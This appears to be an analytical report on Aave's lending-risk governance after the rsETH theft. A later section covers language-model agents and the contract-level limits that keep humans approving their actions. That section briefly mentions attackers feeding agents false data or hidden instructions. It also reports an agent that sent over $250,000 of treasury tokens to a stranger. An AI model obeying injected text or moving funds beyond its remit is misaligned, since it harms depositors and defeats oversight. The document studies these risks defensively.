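Users could borrow $93 against $100 of rsETH because of E-Mode, an Aave setting that allows higher limits when the prices of collateral and debt normally move together. In April 2025 TokenLogic proposed an LTV of 93% and a liquidation threshold of 95% for rsETH in *[ARFC] LRT and wstETH Unification*. It said the change would let rsETH compete on equal terms with two rival restaking tokens, ezETH and weETH, and cited favorable feedback from Aave's risk firms, of which Chaos Labs was then the main one. In its resignation post, Chaos Labs claimed "zero material bad debt" since 2022, but it had been in charge while these limits were in force.

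Matching a competitor's limits is a commercial argument, but it is a weak safety argument because two tokens with similar price histories can depend on quite different bridges. A forum member who checked the LayerZero settings found that 17 of Kelp's 18 routes into Ethereum needed only one verifier, and the eighteenth needed two, including that same one. On April 2, 2025, six days before TokenLogic's proposal, Kelp had set up the route that the attacker later used. Anyone could have read the setting from the blockchain during the 381 days before the theft.

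A single check at the time of listing would not have been enough, because Kelp kept adding routes and set up the latest one 17 days before the theft. The forum member suggested that Aave document a token's bridge settings when listing it and check them again before raising any limit. Robby Greenfield went further in *[TEMP CHECK] Post-rsETH Collateral Framework*, calling the loss "an Aave collateral-listing problem" and proposing lower limits for tokens with several layers of wrapping.

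### Could different settings have helped?

With an LTV of 75% instead of 93%, the attacker could have borrowed about a fifth less against the same tokens. If Kelp had spread the shortfall over all holders, a 15% fall would have left $85 of collateral behind each $75 loan, and Aave would have had no bad debt from the attacker's loans. If only bridged copies had lost value, the bad debt would still have been about $49 per $100 of collateral. The lower limit would also have cut the maximum leverage from 14 times to 4, driving away most of the people who used rsETH on Aave for looping.

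The cap offered more protection, but what counted was the free room under it. Someone who gets tokens for nothing can borrow at most

maximum loss = LTV × price × room under the cap

up to the cash in the pool. With 53,400 tokens at about $2,473 each and an LTV of 93%, this gives $123 million, almost exactly what the attacker borrowed on the main market. A tenth of the room would have meant a tenth of the loss there. Risk firms normally raise a cap before it fills, and Chaos Labs' caps oracle had done this automatically on other networks, so routine management keeps recreating the room that an attacker needs. A limit on how fast deposits can grow would address this more directly than a lower cap.

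Interest rates could not have helped, because the attacker never planned to repay. Using a market price would probably not have helped either. In the Resolv attack, nearly all the borrowing came after the token's price had fallen, but the rsETH thief had stolen the tokens and did not need to wait for a lower price.

The best defense would have been a faster freeze. The Guardian took 85 minutes to act, while the attacker finished on the main market in 15. The bridge contract's balance fell from 116,723 rsETH to 223 in one block, and a program comparing that balance with the number of copies on other chains could have detected the theft at once. LlamaRisk had proposed a similar automatic freeze for USDe in October 2025. An attacker who combined the theft and the deposit in one transaction would have beaten any such monitor. The remaining defenses would then have been the bridge check and the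 room under the cap, both of which people had decided months earlier.

### A new contract for LlamaRisk

LlamaRisk asked for a larger contract in May, three weeks after the theft. Aave would pay it 1.5 million GHO immediately, another 1.5 million GHO over a year, and 5,000 AAVE, a total of about $3.5 million at April's token price. In return, the firm would cover V3, V4 and Horizon, Aave's market for tokenized real-world assets, and increase its staff from 16 to more than 20. The vote on Snapshot, Aave's off-chain voting site, ended on May 10 with about 343,000 AAVE in favor and 0.11 against. That was half as many votes as had approved the Risk Agents six months earlier.

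Chaos Labs had thought this work, including its meetings with institutional clients, needed at least $8 million. Either LlamaRisk can work much more cheaply, or Aave is buying less. LlamaRisk also promised to drop its other clients within six months. This should help it concentrate, but it will then depend on Aave for all its income, whereas Gauntlet and Chaos Labs had other clients. LlamaRisk agreed to raise sensitive matters privately with Aave Labs and the other contractors before making them public. This may prevent a panic, but it could delay criticism like that which LlamaRisk published about Chaos Labs in February.

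LlamaRisk mainly proposed to replace Chaos Labs' private servers with software that the DAO controls. The firm would build risk oracles on the Chainlink Runtime Environment (CRE), a service that runs programs outside the blockchain and delivers their results to contracts. The DAO would share ownership of the administration panel. Nobody could change or shut down a program without the DAO's explicit consent, and the programs would keep running if LlamaRisk left.

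Aave would still need people who understand the programs well enough to adjust them, and it would rely more on Chainlink, which already supplies most of its prices. The consent rule may also cause delays. At Moonwell, a governance delay that nobody could shorten kept a wrong price in place for days.

### What a workflow ID proves

Each program in CRE is called a workflow and has an ID, a short string computed from the program. Changing even one line produces a different ID. If Aave Labs reviews the program that sets supply caps and records its ID, anyone can then compare that ID with the one attached to each cap update. The IDs would no longer match if LlamaRisk replaced the program.

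A match proves that the approved version of the program produced the update, but not that the program's method is sound or its input data correct. It is also of little use to someone who cannot read the program. In April, LlamaRisk said the off-chain code would be accessible to Aave Labs and "trusted partners," a much smaller group than the token holders who vote on it.

The ID would have helped with only one of the two failures in February and March. After the slope2 cut in February, a changed ID would have revealed a last-minute edit to the program, and LlamaRisk's planned public registry of settings would have shown a new floor. But if the cut came from an unpublished rule that had been in the program from the start, the ID would have matched every time, and only someone who read the code would have found the rule.

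As far as the public record shows, the software involved in the wstETH error ran as its developers had written it, so the ID would have matched. Preventing that error requires a test of the resulting price, which LlamaRisk had proposed separately.

Most of the new system was still a plan in the spring. In April, the only CRE product in operation was LlamaGuard NAV, which prices assets on Horizon within set bounds. The May proposal listed PT prices, interest rates, caps, CAPO and an automatic freeze for USDe as future work. On June 15, LlamaRisk was still recommending individual cap changes through the manual steward, including an increase from 110,000 to 123,000 for osETH, a staked-ether token from StakeWise. Deposits stood at 103,855, so the change tripled the room for new deposits. The recommendation came eight weeks after the rsETH loss and five months before LlamaRisk proposed freezing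 osETH.

### Higher limits for bitcoin, a freeze for smaller tokens

In September 2026 a proposal on Aave's forum recommended higher limits for ether and bitcoin. Thompson (2026) reports in *DeFi Lending Reprices Risk as Liquidations Return* that the proposal used data on volatility, oracle updates and liquidations from the year ending in August. It would raise the LTV for WBTC and cbBTC, two tokens that represent bitcoin, from 73% to 81% and their liquidation threshold to 85%. Wright (2026) calculated in *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips* that a borrower at the maximum LTV could then withstand a price fall of 4.7% before liquidation, down from 6.4%.

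Lenders have more reason to care about how far the price can fall between the start of liquidation and the first loss. The old 6.4% cushion implies a threshold of 78%. At that threshold, with a 5% liquidation bonus, bitcoin could fall 18% after liquidation begins before lenders lost money. At a threshold of 85%, it could fall only 11%. On October 10, 2025, bitcoin fell more than 12% in half an hour. Liquidators usually act within seconds, so a fall like that need not cause losses, but the higher threshold leaves them less time if the network is congested, as it was in March 2020.

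Under the steward's limits, the LTV increase would have taken at least 45 days, so the proposal needed the usual two votes.

While this proposal would loosen limits on the most widely traded collateral, LlamaRisk moved to remove other tokens. In July it had proposed winding down little-used assets (*[ARFC] Low Adoption Asset Deprecation on Aave V3*), including CRV, whose deposits on the main market had shrunk to $2.2 million. On November 10 it proposed limiting the main Ethereum market to established, easily sold collateral. Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026) put the collateral affected at $1.33 billion and the debt at $1.03 billion.

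The headline figure overstates the change, because Aave had already frozen rsETH and tBTC, a bitcoin token. The three largest new freezes, of osETH, rETH and LBTC, covered $538.6 million of collateral, according to EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026). Existing loans would stay open, but nobody could deposit more of these tokens or take out new loans against them.

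LlamaRisk argued that people who deposit WETH or stablecoins bear the risk of bridges and restaking services without extra pay, while loopers keep the profit. The rsETH loss supports this argument. LlamaRisk wanted tokens like rsETH to move to V4, where each market has its own limits and borrowers with riskier collateral pay higher rates. But V4's total lending was just over $600 million in mid-November, according to EconoTimes, which was less than the debt that would have to move.

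The list of tokens that would stay on the main market includes weETH, one of the two restaking tokens whose limits were the model for rsETH's. LlamaRisk presumably considers weETH safer than rsETH because it is larger and easier to sell, but weETH also depends on restaking.

On November 11, the founder of StakeWise, which issues osETH, asked for a separate vote on that token. The next day Rocket Pool, which issues rETH, asked Aave to take its token out of the proposal and assess it under Aave's own risk framework, as EconoTimes' *Rocket Pool Seeks a Separate Aave Risk Review for rETH Token* (2026) reported. Both issuers had an interest in keeping their tokens on Aave's largest market, but the figures support Rocket Pool's request. Borrowers owed $256.6 million of WETH against $279.4 million of osETH, or 92%, which is typical of looping. Against $81.8 million of rETH they owed $35.4 million,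 or 43%, mostly in stablecoins. If rETH fell against ether by enough to wipe out the margin on most osETH loans, the average rETH loan would still be well covered.

Freezing a token also removes its risk slowly. Seven months after Aave froze rsETH, borrowers on the main market still owed about $600 million against it. LlamaRisk planned to negotiate with issuers and large borrowers first, and to consider gradual threshold cuts or higher borrowing rates if that failed. As of November 14, it had set no date for a vote.

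## 2026: Language-model agents in risk work and the limits placed on them

The oracles that Chaos Labs ran for Aave and the learned controllers that researchers tested turn market data into a number, such as a cap or an interest rate. A language model instead reads and writes text, and an agent built on one can also use tools, so it can read an alert, look up balances on the blockchain, run a simulation, write code and propose a transaction. Aave's Risk Agents, despite their name, are not language-model agents.

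Language-model agents need different checks from software that only sets parameters. Aave's contracts can confirm that a new cap is within 30% of the old one because the cap is a single number. A language-model agent may produce an analysis, code or a series of transactions, and no numerical range covers all of those.

### Gauntlet's agent, Aria

Gauntlet began using an in-house agent called Aria in the first quarter of 2026. *Building Risk-Aware AI Agents for Vault Curation* (He and Chitra, 2026) described it that August, when the firm managed risk on more than $1.5 billion of deposits. Aria handles alerts about prices that drift from their peg, jumps in utilization, and loans close to liquidation. It separates conditions that will probably correct themselves from those that need a person, and posts its analysis. It also drafts and reviews code and helps with research, documentation and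 new vaults.

A model's knowledge of crypto protocols goes out of date within months, so Aria works from a knowledge base that Gauntlet keeps current and treats the state of the blockchain as the final authority. It can also test an action on a copy of the blockchain.

Aria's changes to any live system take effect only after one or two people approve them. Gauntlet enforces this rule in its infrastructure, outside the model, and keeps its signing keys where the model can't read them. The model therefore can't skip the approval, even if it reaches a bad conclusion. Gauntlet decided against building on a commercial product such as ChatGPT or Claude because another company would have controlled these safeguards.

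By August, Aria had sorted more than 450 alerts and reviewed more than 200 proposed code changes, and people had approved and merged 61 code changes that it wrote. These counts don't show how often Aria was right. An overall accuracy rate could also mislead. If 20 of the 450 alerts were real emergencies, an agent that called every alert harmless would be correct 96% of the time and miss all 20. The useful figures are the share of real emergencies that Aria dismissed and the share of its escalations that were false alarms. To get the first figure, Gauntlet would have to check what happened after each dismissed alert, which is feasible because 450 alerts come to only two or three a day.

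He and Chitra also don't report how many of Aria's code changes human approvers rejected. If they rejected almost none, either the code is very good or approval has become a formality. Human reviewers at Moonwell had approved a faulty change that a language model co-wrote.

### Why people still approve every important action

He and Chitra give four reasons for keeping people in charge. The first is that nobody should be able to move depositors' money alone. Gauntlet already requires several signatures from its own staff and applies the same rule to agents. This reason would hold even if the models became much better.

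The second is that crypto markets change suddenly. An oracle failure or a hack can create conditions within one block that are absent from the data of a model trained on calm markets. But waiting for approval also does the most harm then, because every minute of delay in an attack like the one on Resolv can add to the loss. Approval makes more sense for actions that add risk than for actions that remove it, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken deposit. A mistaken pause can still cause problems, as Aave found when it had to restore a borrow cap that Chaos Labs had cut to 1.

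Another reason is that some facts are not on the blockchain. The credit risk of a tokenized loan depends on legal documents, servicing arrangements and company balance sheets, and He and Chitra expect this to remain work for human analysts. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because language models read long documents well. Checking whether the documents are true and complete is harder, and a person with contacts at the borrower may have an advantage there.

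The last reason is that a curator can't experiment the way an online shop can, because a bad test could lose deposits rather than a few sales. Gauntlet therefore wants to block harmful actions instead of only training an agent to avoid them. The firm could still test Aria without risking money by replaying past crises or recording what it would have done. Those tests would measure Aria's judgment but not how borrowers and rival vaults would respond, which simulations of learned controllers also didn't measure. He and Chitra list rigorous evaluation among the problems they haven't solved.

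Sentora's *The Smart Vault Paradigm* argues that curation has to pass from people to AI agents because people can't watch so many markets at once. It cites the Resolv attack as evidence, although automatic allocation probably made the loss from that attack larger. Sentora's page promotes a downloadable paper and gives no results from a live vault.

### What a Merkle root can and can't limit

Gauntlet plans to give agents more freedom in stages, starting with narrow permissions enforced by a contract. It would use Aera, its own vault system, in which the owner of a vault decides which actions are possible and a "guardian" carries them out. (Aave's Guardian, the group that can freeze markets, is something else.)

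The owner writes a list of permitted calls, each naming a contract, a function and limits on its inputs. The list might be:

- A: deposit USDC in market 1
- B: withdraw USDC from market 1
- C: deposit USDC in market 2
- D: withdraw USDC from market 2

A hash function turns any data into a short string, and changing the data changes the string. The owner hashes each call, then hashes the results in pairs until one string remains:

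root = hash(hash(hA, hB), hash(hC, hD))

The vault needs to store only this string, called the Merkle root. To make call C, the guardian submits C together with hD and hash(hA, hB). The vault hashes C, combines it with the other two strings and compares the result with the stored root. If the guardian tries to send USDC to an outside address, it can't supply strings that produce the right root, so the vault rejects the call. Even a list of 1,000 calls needs only ten extra strings per call.

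Gauntlet's *Guardian Model* adds checks called hooks, which run before or after a call. A hook can reject a swap if its price is too far from an oracle's, or a deposit that would put too much of the vault in one place. A failed check cancels the whole transaction. One vault can have several guardians, each with its own root, so an agent could start with a single type of transfer on a single vault. Any guardian can pause a vault's operations within one block, but only the owner or someone the owner has designated can resume them.

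The main strength of these limits is that they don't depend on the model's judgment. In *Where DeFi Curator Risk Management Breaks*, written for the security firm MixBytes, Yurov warns that attackers could feed an agent false data or hide instructions in text that it reads. Even a deceived agent can't make a call that isn't on the list. Yurov's entry on AI agents describes no actual incident.

A permitted call can still do harm, because the market can change after the owner writes the list of permitted calls. "Deposit USDC in market 1" stays on the list after the collateral in market 1 becomes worthless. Something similar happened at Resolv, where automatic allocations stayed within limits that curators had set. Yurov considers this the most expensive way for a local failure to become a loss for a whole vault.

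Calls that are harmless individually can also add up to a large loss. If a hook allows each swap to lose 0.5%, a hundred swaps back and forth can lose 39% of the money. Aera has a daily loss limit for this reason, but Cantina's security audit, *aera-contracts-v3*, found that a guardian could get around the limit using only permitted swaps. In the auditors' test, the vault lost about 26,600 DAI, but the hook recorded a loss of about 400 DAI. Aera's developers have fixed the error.

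Like a workflow ID at Aave, the root proves that someone approved an action in advance, not that the action is wise. Gauntlet acknowledges in its security documentation that the quality of a vault's strategy still depends on Gauntlet's own off-chain analysis.

### Errors by agents that already handle money

Gauntlet reports no errors by Aria, and no other curator appears to have published a first-hand account of a mistake by a language-model agent. The nearest public case is from outside risk work. AI Productivity's *AI Agent Tried to Send $4, Accidentally Transferred $250K From Its Treasury* reports that on February 22, 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which managed the treasury of a joke token, responded to a stranger's plea for a small sum by sending tokens worth more than $250,000. The article says this was about 5% of the treasury, but the agent's post called it "my entire holdings,"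 so the details are uncertain. Whichever account is right, a limit on transfer size would have prevented the loss.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of investment agents in decentralized finance, concludes from earlier benchmarks that language models are still unreliable as independent traders, and reports that the agents' developers broadly agree. Those benchmarks test whether a model can make a profit, which is a different skill from noticing that a market has stopped working properly. The study also notes that anyone can launch such an agent under a pseudonym and raise money for it by selling a token.

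### An agent that works for the borrower

Agents can also protect borrowers from liquidation. Existing tools usually follow a fixed rule, such as repaying part of a loan when its health factor falls below 1.1. Spadea and Seneviratne (2026), in *From Risk to Rescue*, built an agent that estimates how soon a liquidation is likely. It is a statistical model, not a language model, and uses survival analysis, a method for estimating the time until an event. It expresses risk as a return period:

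return period = 7 days / probability of the event within 7 days

A 10% chance of liquidation in the next week gives a return period of 70 days, and a 50% chance gives 14 days. The agent also calculates return periods for the borrower's next repayment, deposit, withdrawal and loan. If liquidation has the shortest return period or the worst trend, the agent repays debt or adds collateral, whichever the borrower would probably have done sooner. It starts with the smallest possible amount and doubles it until liquidation is no longer the most pressing event.

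Spadea and Seneviratne tested the agent on records from Aave V3 on the Polygon network, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They replayed the histories of 4,882 high-risk user profiles in a simulator, once with the agent's action and once without. Without it, 1,693 ended in liquidation. The agent prevented 1,470 of these, or 87%, and caused no new liquidations.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because repaying debt or adding collateral always raises the health factor. The first depends on what the simulator leaves out:

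- It excludes liquidations that came too fast for anyone to react, and so the sudden crashes in which borrowers most need help.
- It estimates how much money each user had available from that user's Aave transactions, then multiplies the estimate by 1.5.
- It assumes that users would have made the same later transactions after a rescue, although someone with a safer loan might well borrow more.
- It reproduces about 75% of the liquidations that actually occurred.

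Spadea and Seneviratne also argue that fixed rules fail in these cases, but they publish no results for a fixed rule on the same users and don't report how much money the agent spent. Anyone can avoid liquidation by adding enough collateral, so the test is whether the agent does it more cheaply than the 1.1 rule.

### How quickly people with emergency powers act

These agents still leave the important decisions to people, so it matters how quickly people act. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) covers 705 losses in decentralized finance from 2016 to 2026. An emergency power such as a pause or a freeze could in principle have helped in 601 of them, which totaled $9.6 billion. People used such powers in 130 cases.

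Elem and Talmon could verify the timing and outcome in only 52 cases:

| Who held the power | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average share of the loss contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council with a limited mandate | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The table is good evidence about speed, but it only weakly shows which arrangement saves more money. The five voting cases, which seem to do best in the last column, are mostly recoveries. In two of them, others had already frozen the stolen money before a vote decided what to do with it. Keyholders probably also face the fastest attacks, which would lower their average.

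Even 30 minutes is often too long, and that time is counted from the first credible alert rather than from the start of the attack. The rsETH thief had finished on Aave's main market before Aave's Guardian acted. Elem and Talmon class the Guardian as a council. An agent that sorts alerts could help people notice a problem sooner, but several people would still have to sign before a council could act.

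Losses are also very unequal, with fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents accounting for about 80% of the money lost. Elem and Talmon say this fits a power law, a distribution in which rare events dominate the total, but a test result like theirs normally counts against the fitted curve. The count is better evidence, and it implies that an agent could handle hundreds of routine alerts well and still fail in the one event that determines whether depositors lose money.

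Some newer systems try to stop harmful transactions before they take effect. The network Linea adopted one called the Phylax Credible Layer in January 2026. Protocols register rules, and the operator that orders transactions simulates each one and drops any that break a rule. For example, a rule can forbid any single transaction from making a healthy account liquidatable. That rule would have blocked Aave's faulty wstETH price update in March, but it would also have blocked every update reporting a real price fall that made a loan unsafe. A usable rule would have to be narrower, like the test that LlamaRisk proposed for new price caps.

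### How long such powers should last

A power to pause is safer if it expires, but it can expire too soon. When an attacker exploited the exchange Balancer in November 2025, the team paused the pools whose pause window was still open, which limited the loss there. The window had closed in older pools, and nobody could stop the attack on them. Elem and Talmon therefore recommend ending such powers only after the code reaches a security milestone, and requiring councils to seek regular renewal. After the same attack, the emergency group at StakeWise, the issuer of osETH, recovered $20.7 million and then started a vote to give up the power it had used.

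Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, a survey published in November, propose judging emergency power by five properties:

- what it can affect
- what triggers it
- who holds it
- how long it lasts and whether someone can reverse it
- whether token holders can review its use and replace the holder

By this standard, an agent that can pause one vault until the owner lifts the pause is very different from one that holds a key to rewrite the vault's code, even if people call both "emergency access." Madhwal and colleagues also note that a timelock helps only if someone has the authority to cancel a bad change during the delay.

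The survey's figures on voting raise doubts about the last property. In 52 DAOs, the largest delegate held a median of 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held 98%. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the researchers could calculate it, the largest delegate could meet the minimum turnout alone. Review by token holders may therefore mean review by one or two people. Madhwal and colleagues caution that these figures don't show that large delegates coordinate or that anyone has captured a DAO. Their sample also excludes DAOs that vote only off the blockchain.

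### Would many agents act alike?

If several curators use similar models, their agents might make the same mistake at the same time. The OECD, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements have named correlated model behavior as a risk to financial markets, according to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026).

The most direct test is by Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. If these leftover parts were independent, they would cancel out as more agents joined the market. If they are correlated, some of the variance remains:

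variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance for one model, N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between them. Ross and colleagues measured a σ² of 0.021 and a second term of about 0.010, which implies a ρ of nearly 0.5. The average of eight independent agents would have a variance of about 0.003. With this correlation the variance is about 0.011, more than half that of a single agent, and adding agents can't bring it below about 0.010.

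More capable models were more correlated with each other, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. If this is right, spreading vaults among models from several companies would help less than one might expect. But the 21 pairs tested come from only seven models and overlap heavily, so the statistical tests probably overstate the finding's certainty.

In a simulated market for one asset, language-model traders brought the price closer to its true value when their information was accurate. Ross and colleagues then gave every trader the same false commentary, claiming the asset was worth 25–30% less than its true value. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Because all the traders read the same text, the experiment is better evidence of the danger of a shared false source than of the danger of similar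 training.

Other studies found less similarity. The 15 models in *Machine Spirits* (2026) behaved quite differently from one another, although markets that mixed them could still be unstable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which agents began to follow the crowd, though only weakly, when told to maximize profit. In Federal Reserve experiments summarized in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), agents copied others less than human subjects did.

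All of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey from November 2026, found no study measuring herding among agents in live trading, and none of the experiments described here involved a lending market. Lending vaults can also act alike without language models, as the automated ones did at Resolv.

Curated vaults would be a good place to look for the effect, because their transactions are public. Zbandut and Goldstein have measured how closely curators' balances move together. To separate the influence of a shared model from that of shared token prices, researchers would need to know which model each curator uses. He and Chitra name the program that runs Aria, but not the language model behind it.
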